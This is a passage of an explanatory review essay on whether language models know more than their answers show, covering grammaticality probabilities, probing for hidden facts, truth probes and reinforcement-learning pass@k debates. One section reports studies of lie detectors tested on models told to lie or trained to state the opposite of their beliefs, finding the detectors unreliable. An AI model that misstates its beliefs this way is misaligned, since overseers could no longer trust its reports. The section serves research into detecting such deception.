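The overlap has an explanation that doesn't require the models to be ignorant. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a sentence can be improbable because of what it means as well as how it is built. They write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

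$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the message and $g$ is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if the speaker makes an error. If errors are rare and each message has one grammatical form, the grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message, so $\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$. For a partner $s'$ with one error,

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

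where $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error and $A$ is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. A single sentence offers nothing to subtract.

Suppose every error makes a sentence 100 times less probable, and one message is much more common than another.

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical partner |
|---|---|---|
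| Common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

This invented model gets both pairs right, but no probability cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the rare grammatical sentence is less probable than the common ungrammatical one. GPT-2, a real model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

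The 2025 paper tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one was never above 75%, even after corrections for length and word frequency. (Guessing gives 50%.)

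So the critics' result is what one would expect whether or not a model has learned grammar, and the case for hidden knowledge depends on the pairs. A score of 80% on the pairs is good but well below the near-perfect scores on the 80 sentences of the original dispute. Three of the five authors also wrote the 2024 defence of the models, so an independent test would be welcome.

A model could also pass some pairs without having learned any grammar, because "child has" is a more common sequence than "child have". Better pairs rule this out. After "The keys to the cabinet", a program that only counted neighbouring words would give "is" the higher probability, since "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". A model that gives "are" the higher probability must have used the earlier word "keys". The pair works as a control because the researcher knows what a method without grammar would answer.

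### What a question adds

A model trained on text with the word "grammatical" removed would learn the same sentence structures as any other model, but it couldn't answer the question Dentella and colleagues asked. To answer, a model needs to know the grammar, understand the question, and use its knowledge of the grammar to produce a yes or no. Linguists call such answers metalinguistic judgments because they are statements about language.

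*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* shows this loss in a case where the model clearly has the information. After the words "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", a model computes a probability for "wings". The researchers then put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions would give "wings" the same probability both times. In most cases, the six tested models gave it a lower probability when asked, and the two measures agreed less as the question became less like plain next-word prediction.

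But the same experiments partly support the critics. When the researchers asked models about grammar, those that beat chance did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one alone. Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one, whether researchers ask the model or read its probabilities.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an idea from child psychology. A young child may fail a test because she can't follow the question or remember the instructions, while an older child can easily do both. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would affect weak models most, and tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

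On grammar, the gap between the scores from asking models and from reading their probabilities shrank as models grew, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.046). Two of the five model families showed no such trend, and their models scored near chance when asked, whatever their size. The evidence that the gap shrank with size was stronger for word prediction. Copies of one model saved at different stages of its training showed a similar pattern, with probabilities that reflected good predictions well before the model could report them.

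One of the other tasks shows how an easier test can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and tempting answers on problems like this. Small models gave slightly more to the correct answer, while larger models gave more to the tempting one. But the small models gave much more probability to odd answers than to either of these. They passed because the test left out the answers to which they gave the most probability, so their passing is poor evidence that they could solve the problems.

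Newer models answer questions about grammar better, at least in English. In 2025, GPT-4o rated "Rats rats rat rat rats" as fully grammatical (it means that rats that other rats inform on also inform on rats) and gave "The price of the tables are on the table" 2 out of 7. It also gave 6 out of 7 to "More dogs have been to the park than Charlie has", which sounds fine but doesn't make a coherent comparison.

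*M-GATE* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested scored at or below chance on its hardest grammar items in Khmer, Japanese, Polish, Tagalog and Fijian. A model's best and worst scores across three runs in the same language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what random variation alone would produce.

Those scores alone can't show whether the models lack the grammar or only the skill of judging it. Finding out would require reading the models' probabilities for the same sentences, and companies often don't give outsiders that access. OpenAI withdrew most of it for one of its models in 2023.

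### Allowances for people and for models

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply a double standard. Researchers tend to conclude that a model lacks an ability when it fails a test, while psychologists ask whether nerves, poor instructions or a lack of motivation could explain a person's failure.

Their best example is a comparison of people and models on sentences with several nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something as well as explaining the task. People's training may have done the same, so the comparison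 is still fair, but the result is weaker evidence that the models had the skill before they saw the examples.

Dentella and colleagues anticipated this kind of defence. They wrote that if critics can reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language. This is the circularity problem again. Millière and Rathkopf partly answer it by arguing that a task demand excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested.

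Researchers can measure the first condition, but the second depends on what "knowing grammar" means. If it means treating grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently, then answering questions about them is a separate skill. If it means recognising an ungrammatical sentence and saying so, as a proofreader must, then asking the model is the right test, and davinci3 failed it.

A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly. Researchers could test this by asking the models only to count positions in the shuffled alphabet. If the models can do that, their failure on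 the puzzles needs another explanation.

### What a probability is evidence of

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the idea that a model's competence, in Chomsky's sense, could be better than its behaviour. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but he argues that more time doesn't help a language model, because it always computes the same probabilities from the same text. He concludes that its errors are errors of competence.

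This is true of a single step in an ordinary model, but not of every model. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that can repeat its internal computation before it predicts a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. The text and the weights stayed the same throughout. So a probability, like a written answer, can understate what a model can work out.

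The probability a model gives a sentence is therefore an output, not competence itself, and it reflects meaning, length and word frequency as well as grammar. It is still useful because a base model was trained to predict text, and reading the probability involves neither asking a question nor randomly sampling an answer. Comparing the two sentences in a pair removes most of the influence of meaning, so the comparison is better evidence of grammatical knowledge than a yes-or-no answer, but only for the feature that differs between the sentences.

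The researcher has to know some grammar to write the pair of sentences. But the program that compares their probabilities isn't told which sentence is correct, so it can't have supplied the answer. A user could rely on davinci3's probabilities to choose between "is" and "are", but would get little help from them with only one sentence and nothing to compare it to.

When several measures are available, someone defending a model can quote the best one. In the 2024 article, the good results for davinci2 and davinci3 came from minimal pairs, and those for GPT-4 came from asking the model. That choice wasn't arbitrary, since linguists had tested language models with minimal pairs for years, and the models could have done badly on them. But reporting only the best of several measures has the same flaw as reporting only the best order of examples in a prompt. Researchers should choose a measure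 before they see the results and use it on every model they compare.

Comparing probabilities requires the same care outside grammar. In a false-belief test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves them to a box. A base model may not answer questions about the story, but a researcher can compare the probabilities of "drawer" and "box" after "Anna looks for her keys in the". A preference for "drawer" proves little by itself, because keys are often in drawers. The researcher also needs a version in which Anna watches the move. If the model still prefers "drawer", it isn't keeping track of what Anna believes.

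## Facts that a model ranks first but does not say

Comparing the probabilities a model gives two sentences can reveal grammatical knowledge that its yes-or-no answers do not show. Those probabilities are still outputs, but some researchers make the stronger claim that a model holds facts that neither its answers nor its probabilities show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined this claim precisely enough to measure it and reported hidden facts in all three models they tested. Their evidence comes from a probe, so its strength depends on whether the probe read the facts out of the model or picked the right answers some other way.

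### Knowledge as a ranking

Because a model's answer can vary from one draw to the next, Gekhman and colleagues score many possible answers to a question. They pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

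Here $q$ is the question, $S$ is the scoring method, $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and $a$ and $\tilde{a}$ are the correct and incorrect answers in a pair. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Full knowledge means $K = 1$.

An external scoring method can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

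In one example from the paper, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
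|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The scores in the next column come from asking the model whether each answer is correct. They give a $K$ of 5/8, because a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

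The probe's scores estimate the chance that an answer is correct, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 50%. This does not affect $K$, which depends only on how the answers' scores compare with each other. By this definition, a model can therefore have full knowledge of a fact even when the probe's score for the right answer is below 50%.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They gave each model about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark.

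For each question, the researchers collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples. Another language model compared these answers with the true one from Wikidata, a public database. For 64% of questions, the true answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

They then trained a linear probe to judge whether an answer was correct. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They compared it with three external methods, which used the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of calling the answer correct.

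The probe gave a higher $K$ than any of the three methods in each of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama.

For 56% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added by hand. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

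Chance can't explain the 9% of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first but never gave it. They make up about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong, whereas a random ranking of the correct answer among 100 wrong ones would put it first only about once in a hundred times. Marking errors are also an unlikely explanation, because people who checked the automatic marker's work found that it had missed almost no correct answers.

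The practical benefit was small. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answers were added to the samples by hand, which requires already knowing them.

### Other ways to pick the right answer

Gekhman and colleagues defend using a single probe by pointing out that one working internal method is enough to show hidden knowledge. But their definition also requires that method to beat every external one, and they tried three. The Llama results suggest that the choice of external methods matters. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking the model whether answers were correct worked much better than the other two external methods. Without that method, the gap would have looked much larger. A better-worded question, or a few solved examples before it, might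 shrink the gap further.

The comparison also favored the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, while the external methods had no training. A fairer test would train an external method on the same labeled questions, for example one that learns to combine the three probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues took care that the probe couldn't learn the test answers during training. They removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets, and for questions about marriages they also checked that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions barely helped, as one would expect if the probe was learning something general.

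The researchers trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly, and took the wrong answers from the model's own more random samples. A probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might only learn to recognise topics the model knows well, which wouldn't help it rank two answers to the same question. If the wrong answers had been invented, the probe could have rejected them simply for being unlikely.

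However, the probe may not have learned to detect truth. The correct answers in its training data all matched the Wikidata entry exactly, and the true answers researchers added to the test also came from Wikidata. The wrong answers all came from the model. If names tend to be fuller or neater in Wikidata than in the model's answers, a probe could favour the added answer without any information about who married whom.

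A scorer could get 8/8 on the Volvo example without any knowledge of buses, by preferring answers that share a word with the question. That rule would put "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above the other four answers. The researchers had removed questions that contained the true answer, but this one remained because it contains only half of it.

A good control would be to add a false answer from Wikidata, such as another person's husband, and count how often the probe ranks it first. If this almost never happened, neat spelling couldn't explain the original result, but if it happened in 9% of questions too, that result would be no evidence of hidden facts. The paper reports no such control, so the 9% is promising, but neat spelling could still explain it.

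### What a probe can learn by itself

The deeper problem is that a network's activations preserve most of the information in its input text. Someone could reconstruct a geography question from the activations of a network that has learned no geography, then train a second network to answer it. The second network would be a very accurate probe, but the knowledge of geography would be in the probe rather than the original network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if no information is lost, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task.

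They proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Suppose a probe has to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a network's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might get label 17 wherever it occurs, and "ran" label 3. The network can't have learned these labels, since the researcher has only just invented them, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

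$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the same kind of probe to ten internal units lowered its accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

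The method has a weak point. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task made one kind of probe appear the least selective, while another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations contain nothing about random labels. But activations contain each word's identity, which is enough for a probe to look up the word's label.

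A random-label control also can't settle the case of *Inside-Out*. Its probe was tested on new facts, and no probe can predict random labels for facts it hasn't seen, so every probe would score about 50%. A control has to rule out the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that might be relying on where in a model's reasoning an internal state came from. It shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so position can't fully explain their success.

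In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, and used a second model as the control. If a probe that reads Gemma's activations can predict Llama's mistakes as well as one that reads Llama's own, the probes may be detecting hard questions and not anything particular to Llama. On complete test sets, probes that read a model's own activations had little or no advantage. But the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so the researchers also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, probes that read a model's own activations were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

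That is evidence that activations contain some information about a model's own memory for facts. It doesn't show that they contain the answer, because a signal that the model will get a question wrong need not identify the right answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary of that work, a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a wrong association as when it's right. Gemma's confusion of the bus with the BMW engine seems to be this kind of error, which makes the probe's success there more surprising, unless the probe used the shared word.

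### Looking for truth without labels

One way to keep a probe from learning the task from labels is to train it without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the correct answer to a question. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. From each version's activations, they then subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe couldn't just detect the last word.

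The probe turns each version into a probability $p$ that it is true. Training looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't mention whether cats are mammals.

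Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Answers based on the models' own output probabilities, corrected for a bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The formula doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. This uses the labels, but only for one yes-or-no choice per test set.

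Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what we would expect if the probe had detected the model's knowledge and not just its next output. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that truth isn't unique in the way the method requires, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Its loss would be zero because its probabilities are perfectly consistent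 and confident, even though they have nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they also ran experiments.

Researchers asked a 70-billion-weight model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to detect which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. That prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so representing her view strongly would help the model predict the text.

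Plots of the activations showed that the model still distinguished positive from negative reviews, but the method picked out whichever difference was most prominent. On ordinary prompts, that difference often matched the right answer, which explains the original results without relying on the logic of negation. Standard methods for finding the largest difference in a set of data did about as well.

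Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both this method and the labelled probes of Azaria and Mitchell, and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One example is the failure on negated sentences, which Levinstein and Herrmann drew on in their later conditions for belief.

Newer probes have not solved the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models told to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. He then tried them on 13 models trained to hold one belief and state the opposite. The probes and a detector based on output probabilities became much less accurate. Only the fourth, which read the models' written reasoning, stayed accurate, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident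 claims about what a model believes.

### Answers lost at the last step

Even when a probe does read an answer from the activations, the model's output probabilities may contain it too. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion, and half the conclusions followed from the premises. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200, so it scored 50%.

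A probe nevertheless scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.4% of the time, on types of problem it had not seen in training. The researchers then scored the conclusions without a probe, by subtracting the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES". This difference was higher for the valid conclusion 88.7% of the time.

The model said "YES" every time because the difference was always above zero. Suppose it is around 6 for valid conclusions and around 4 for invalid ones. The model distinguishes them, but both numbers are positive, so it answers "YES" to both. Requiring at least 5 for a "YES" would correct most of its wrong answers. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold like this on some types of problem and tested it on others, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

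Showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect, with an accuracy of 81.4%. The examples moved the typical difference to about zero but improved the ranking only slightly, from 88.0% to 89.3%. This is unusually direct evidence that examples in a prompt can bring out an ability instead of teaching it.

The paper concludes that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This conclusion holds for its own logic problems, where the probe's lead over the logits shrank to 0.8 points in a model with 8 billion weights. It explains the results of *Inside-Out* less convincingly, because that paper had already compared its probe with output probabilities. A threshold that is too high or too low can't explain a low $K$ either, because adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change their order.

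The same paper's controls pose the more serious challenge to *Inside-Out*. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly, even though checking a conclusion requires its premises. The probe was partly detecting sentences that sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the score dropped to 59.2% without premises but stayed at 91.5% with them, which is good evidence that the model had computed something about the logic.

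In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and researchers used probes to predict which were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes, because the models' mistakes were often unfinished sentences. *Inside-Out* does not include this kind of comparison, though its short names offer fewer such clues.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a much larger gap between probes and outputs. When 50 models had to choose the better of two answers, they agreed with people's choices 45.6% of the time, while a probe on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. The probe was trained on people's choices, so it may have learned some of their taste. The probe had no advantage when the models scored one answer at a time against written criteria, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how the models are asked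 to judge.

### Switching off part of the network

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the network to see what a model uses, not just what a probe can detect. Their study, *Reachability Is Not Realization*, also examines what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

Researchers looked for questions on which a model gave the correct option the highest probability in a multiple-choice comparison but wrote a wrong answer when asked directly. Only 35 of the 303 sets of results they examined met their criterion for this pattern.

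Each layer of a language model usually has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and an MLP block, which then processes each position separately. Li and colleagues switched off a single MLP block in each of six models and asked the same questions again. One of the six had developed the problem only after the researchers deleted some of its weights.

| Model | Failures tested | Repaired: MLP block off | Repaired: attention off | Repaired: whole layer off | Correct answers broken: MLP block off |
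|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 120 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 106 | 85.9% | 23.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B (QAT version) | 118 | 83.1% | 4.2% | 67.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 145 | 67.6% | 33.8% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weights deleted) | 150 | 92.0% | 36.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% |

Switching off a block is the same change for every question, so it can't supply the answers. This makes it much better evidence that the model already had what it needed than a trained probe is.

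A crude change could still repair many failures by accident. If a model always picked the first of two options, making it always pick the second would repair every failure, but it would also break every correct answer. The last column rules this out, since switching off the MLP block broke at most 12% of the correct answers. The attention results also show that disturbing an arbitrary part of the same layer doesn't work nearly as well.

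Li and colleagues also tried to cause the failure. Pushing the block's output in one direction repaired 42.5% to 97.5% of wrong answers, and pushing it in the opposite direction spoiled 10% to 97.5% of correct ones. The effect was strong in some models and weak in others, even though the researchers could choose among three strengths for each push.

Switching off the block would probably raise a benchmark score by less than the repair rates suggest. Those rates apply only to questions on which the model had already ranked the right option first. Suppose a model with Gemma 4 12B's rates had 106 failures of this kind and 600 correct answers. Switching off the block would repair 91 of the failures but break 72 of the correct answers, a net gain of 19.

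The block's role is less clear. It may add a constant push towards certain answers, which would produce the same kind of error as the misplaced threshold in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues also cite work on counting letters in which late parts of a network suppressed information that probes could read in earlier parts.

None of these repaired answers was hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it, because the multiple-choice comparison uses the model's output probabilities. The answers appeared in one kind of output but not another. For facts that only a probe ranks first, the matching experiment would be to find a single change to the network, chosen without using the test questions, that makes Gemma write "Volvo Buses" while still answering its other questions correctly.

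## Whether reinforcement learning reveals ability or creates it

Researchers can look for a hidden ability by letting a model try the same problem many times, without examining its internals. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, one could say that it already has the ability and is just unreliable. Much of the debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on whether that description is fair. Developers use this training to turn base models into reasoning models, and it raises scores in mathematics and programming. It may let a model solve problems the base model could not, or it may only make the base model's occasional right answers more frequent.

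In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to a training problem, say eight. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards, and it isn't shown a solution either. It's therefore plausible that this training can only strengthen abilities the model already has, although practice on easier problems might still help with harder ones.

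### Many tries at the same problem

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for a single try and 87% for 200 tries. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a correct one:

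$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average over all the questions in the benchmark.

Training can raise a model's average chance of solving a question at least once in $k$ tries when $k$ is small, and lower it when $k$ is large. In a made-up benchmark with two questions, the base model has a 50% chance of solving the first question on each try and a 1% chance of solving the second. The trained model's chances are 90% and 0%. With one try, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 25.5%. With 200 tries, the trained model scores 50% and the base model about 93%.

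*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models from the Qwen and Llama families, comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

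They concluded that current training makes a base model's existing reasoning more likely to appear but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, so the base model's ability is the upper limit for the trained model. On AIME24, a set of competition math problems from 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's written solutions probabilities about as high as those of its own more typical solutions. But the probability comparison used only two problems, so it is more an illustration of the conclusion than a test of it.

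### Success by chance

The conclusion depends on counting a problem as within a model's ability if the model solves it at least once in $k$ tries. With no limit on $k$, this definition can't distinguish a capable model from an incapable one. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling any answer that fits within the length limit will eventually appear. Even a network with random weights would reach a pass@k of nearly 100% if $k$ were large enough.

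Any claim about what a model could do in principle needs a limit, and the claim that a base model "could already do" what it does after reinforcement learning needs a limit on the number of tries. Without one, training a program that picks chess moves at random to become a champion would count as adding nothing, because the random program would eventually play the same moves by chance.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number. They also used a sampling setting that excludes the least probable tokens at each step, so some answers could never appear.

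But a model can still succeed by guessing within a realistic number of tries. On questions with four options, uniform guessing gives a pass@8 of $1-0.75^8$, or 90%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 uniform guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Real models don't guess uniformly, so they may do better or worse. A simple control would be to grade the answers sampled for each problem against the correct answer to a different problem. Any matches would then come from the variety of the answers, because the model wasn't trying to solve that other problem.

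Marking the answers also supplies information. Picking the right one of 200 candidates provides up to $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. The answer to a four-option question contains only 2 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 contains about 10. On a multiple-choice test, all the information in the right answer may therefore come from the person who picks it out.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how the user checks the answers. A student who needs the answer key to find the right one of 200 candidates gains nothing from the model. But a success rate of 1% is useful to a programmer with good automatic tests, because she can run all 200 candidate programs and keep one that works without knowing the solution in advance.

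### Checking the reasoning as well

A lucky guess should come with bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems where luck was most likely. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right in fewer than 5% of its tries at each. For 24 of them, at least one solution with the right answer also had correct reasoning. The same was true for 23 of the trained model's 25 problems. On AIME24, it was true for five of six problems for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model.

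These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' rare successes, though the AIME numbers are very small. The programming results support the same conclusion, because a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to write by accident.

Reading every solution takes too long, so other researchers have proposed different measures. Wen and colleagues count a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They argue that, by this measure, training does improve a model's reasoning. The measure requires a reliable judge of reasoning, which is harder to build than a program that compares two numbers.

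*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a share $\tau$ of the model's answers are right. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter right, so any $\tau$ well above 0.25 would exclude it. But such a threshold would also exclude a model that finds a real proof once in a hundred tries. Someone has to decide whether that model has the ability before choosing $\tau$, so the measure can't settle the question by itself.

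### Whether the curves really cross

Later work has questioned whether the curves really cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same sampled answers, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish a crossing. Yang counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some small $k$ and clearly behind at some larger one, using a single margin of error that covers the whole curve.

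Yang applied the test to four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. The curves visibly crossed in all four cases, but three of the crossings failed the test, and the fourth passed only before a correction for the number of models tested. The crossings may still be real, because a test of this size often misses small differences. For another model in the study, he estimates that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the base model's lead.

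Length limits also affected the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts them off more often. At about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in 12.2%. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit. At about 16,000 tokens they crossed but failed the test, and at 32,000 they passed it. So the tight limit had hidden some of the base model's ability.

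Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model after between 11 and 63 tries, but two larger models, with 7 billion weights, showed no clear loss within 128 tries.

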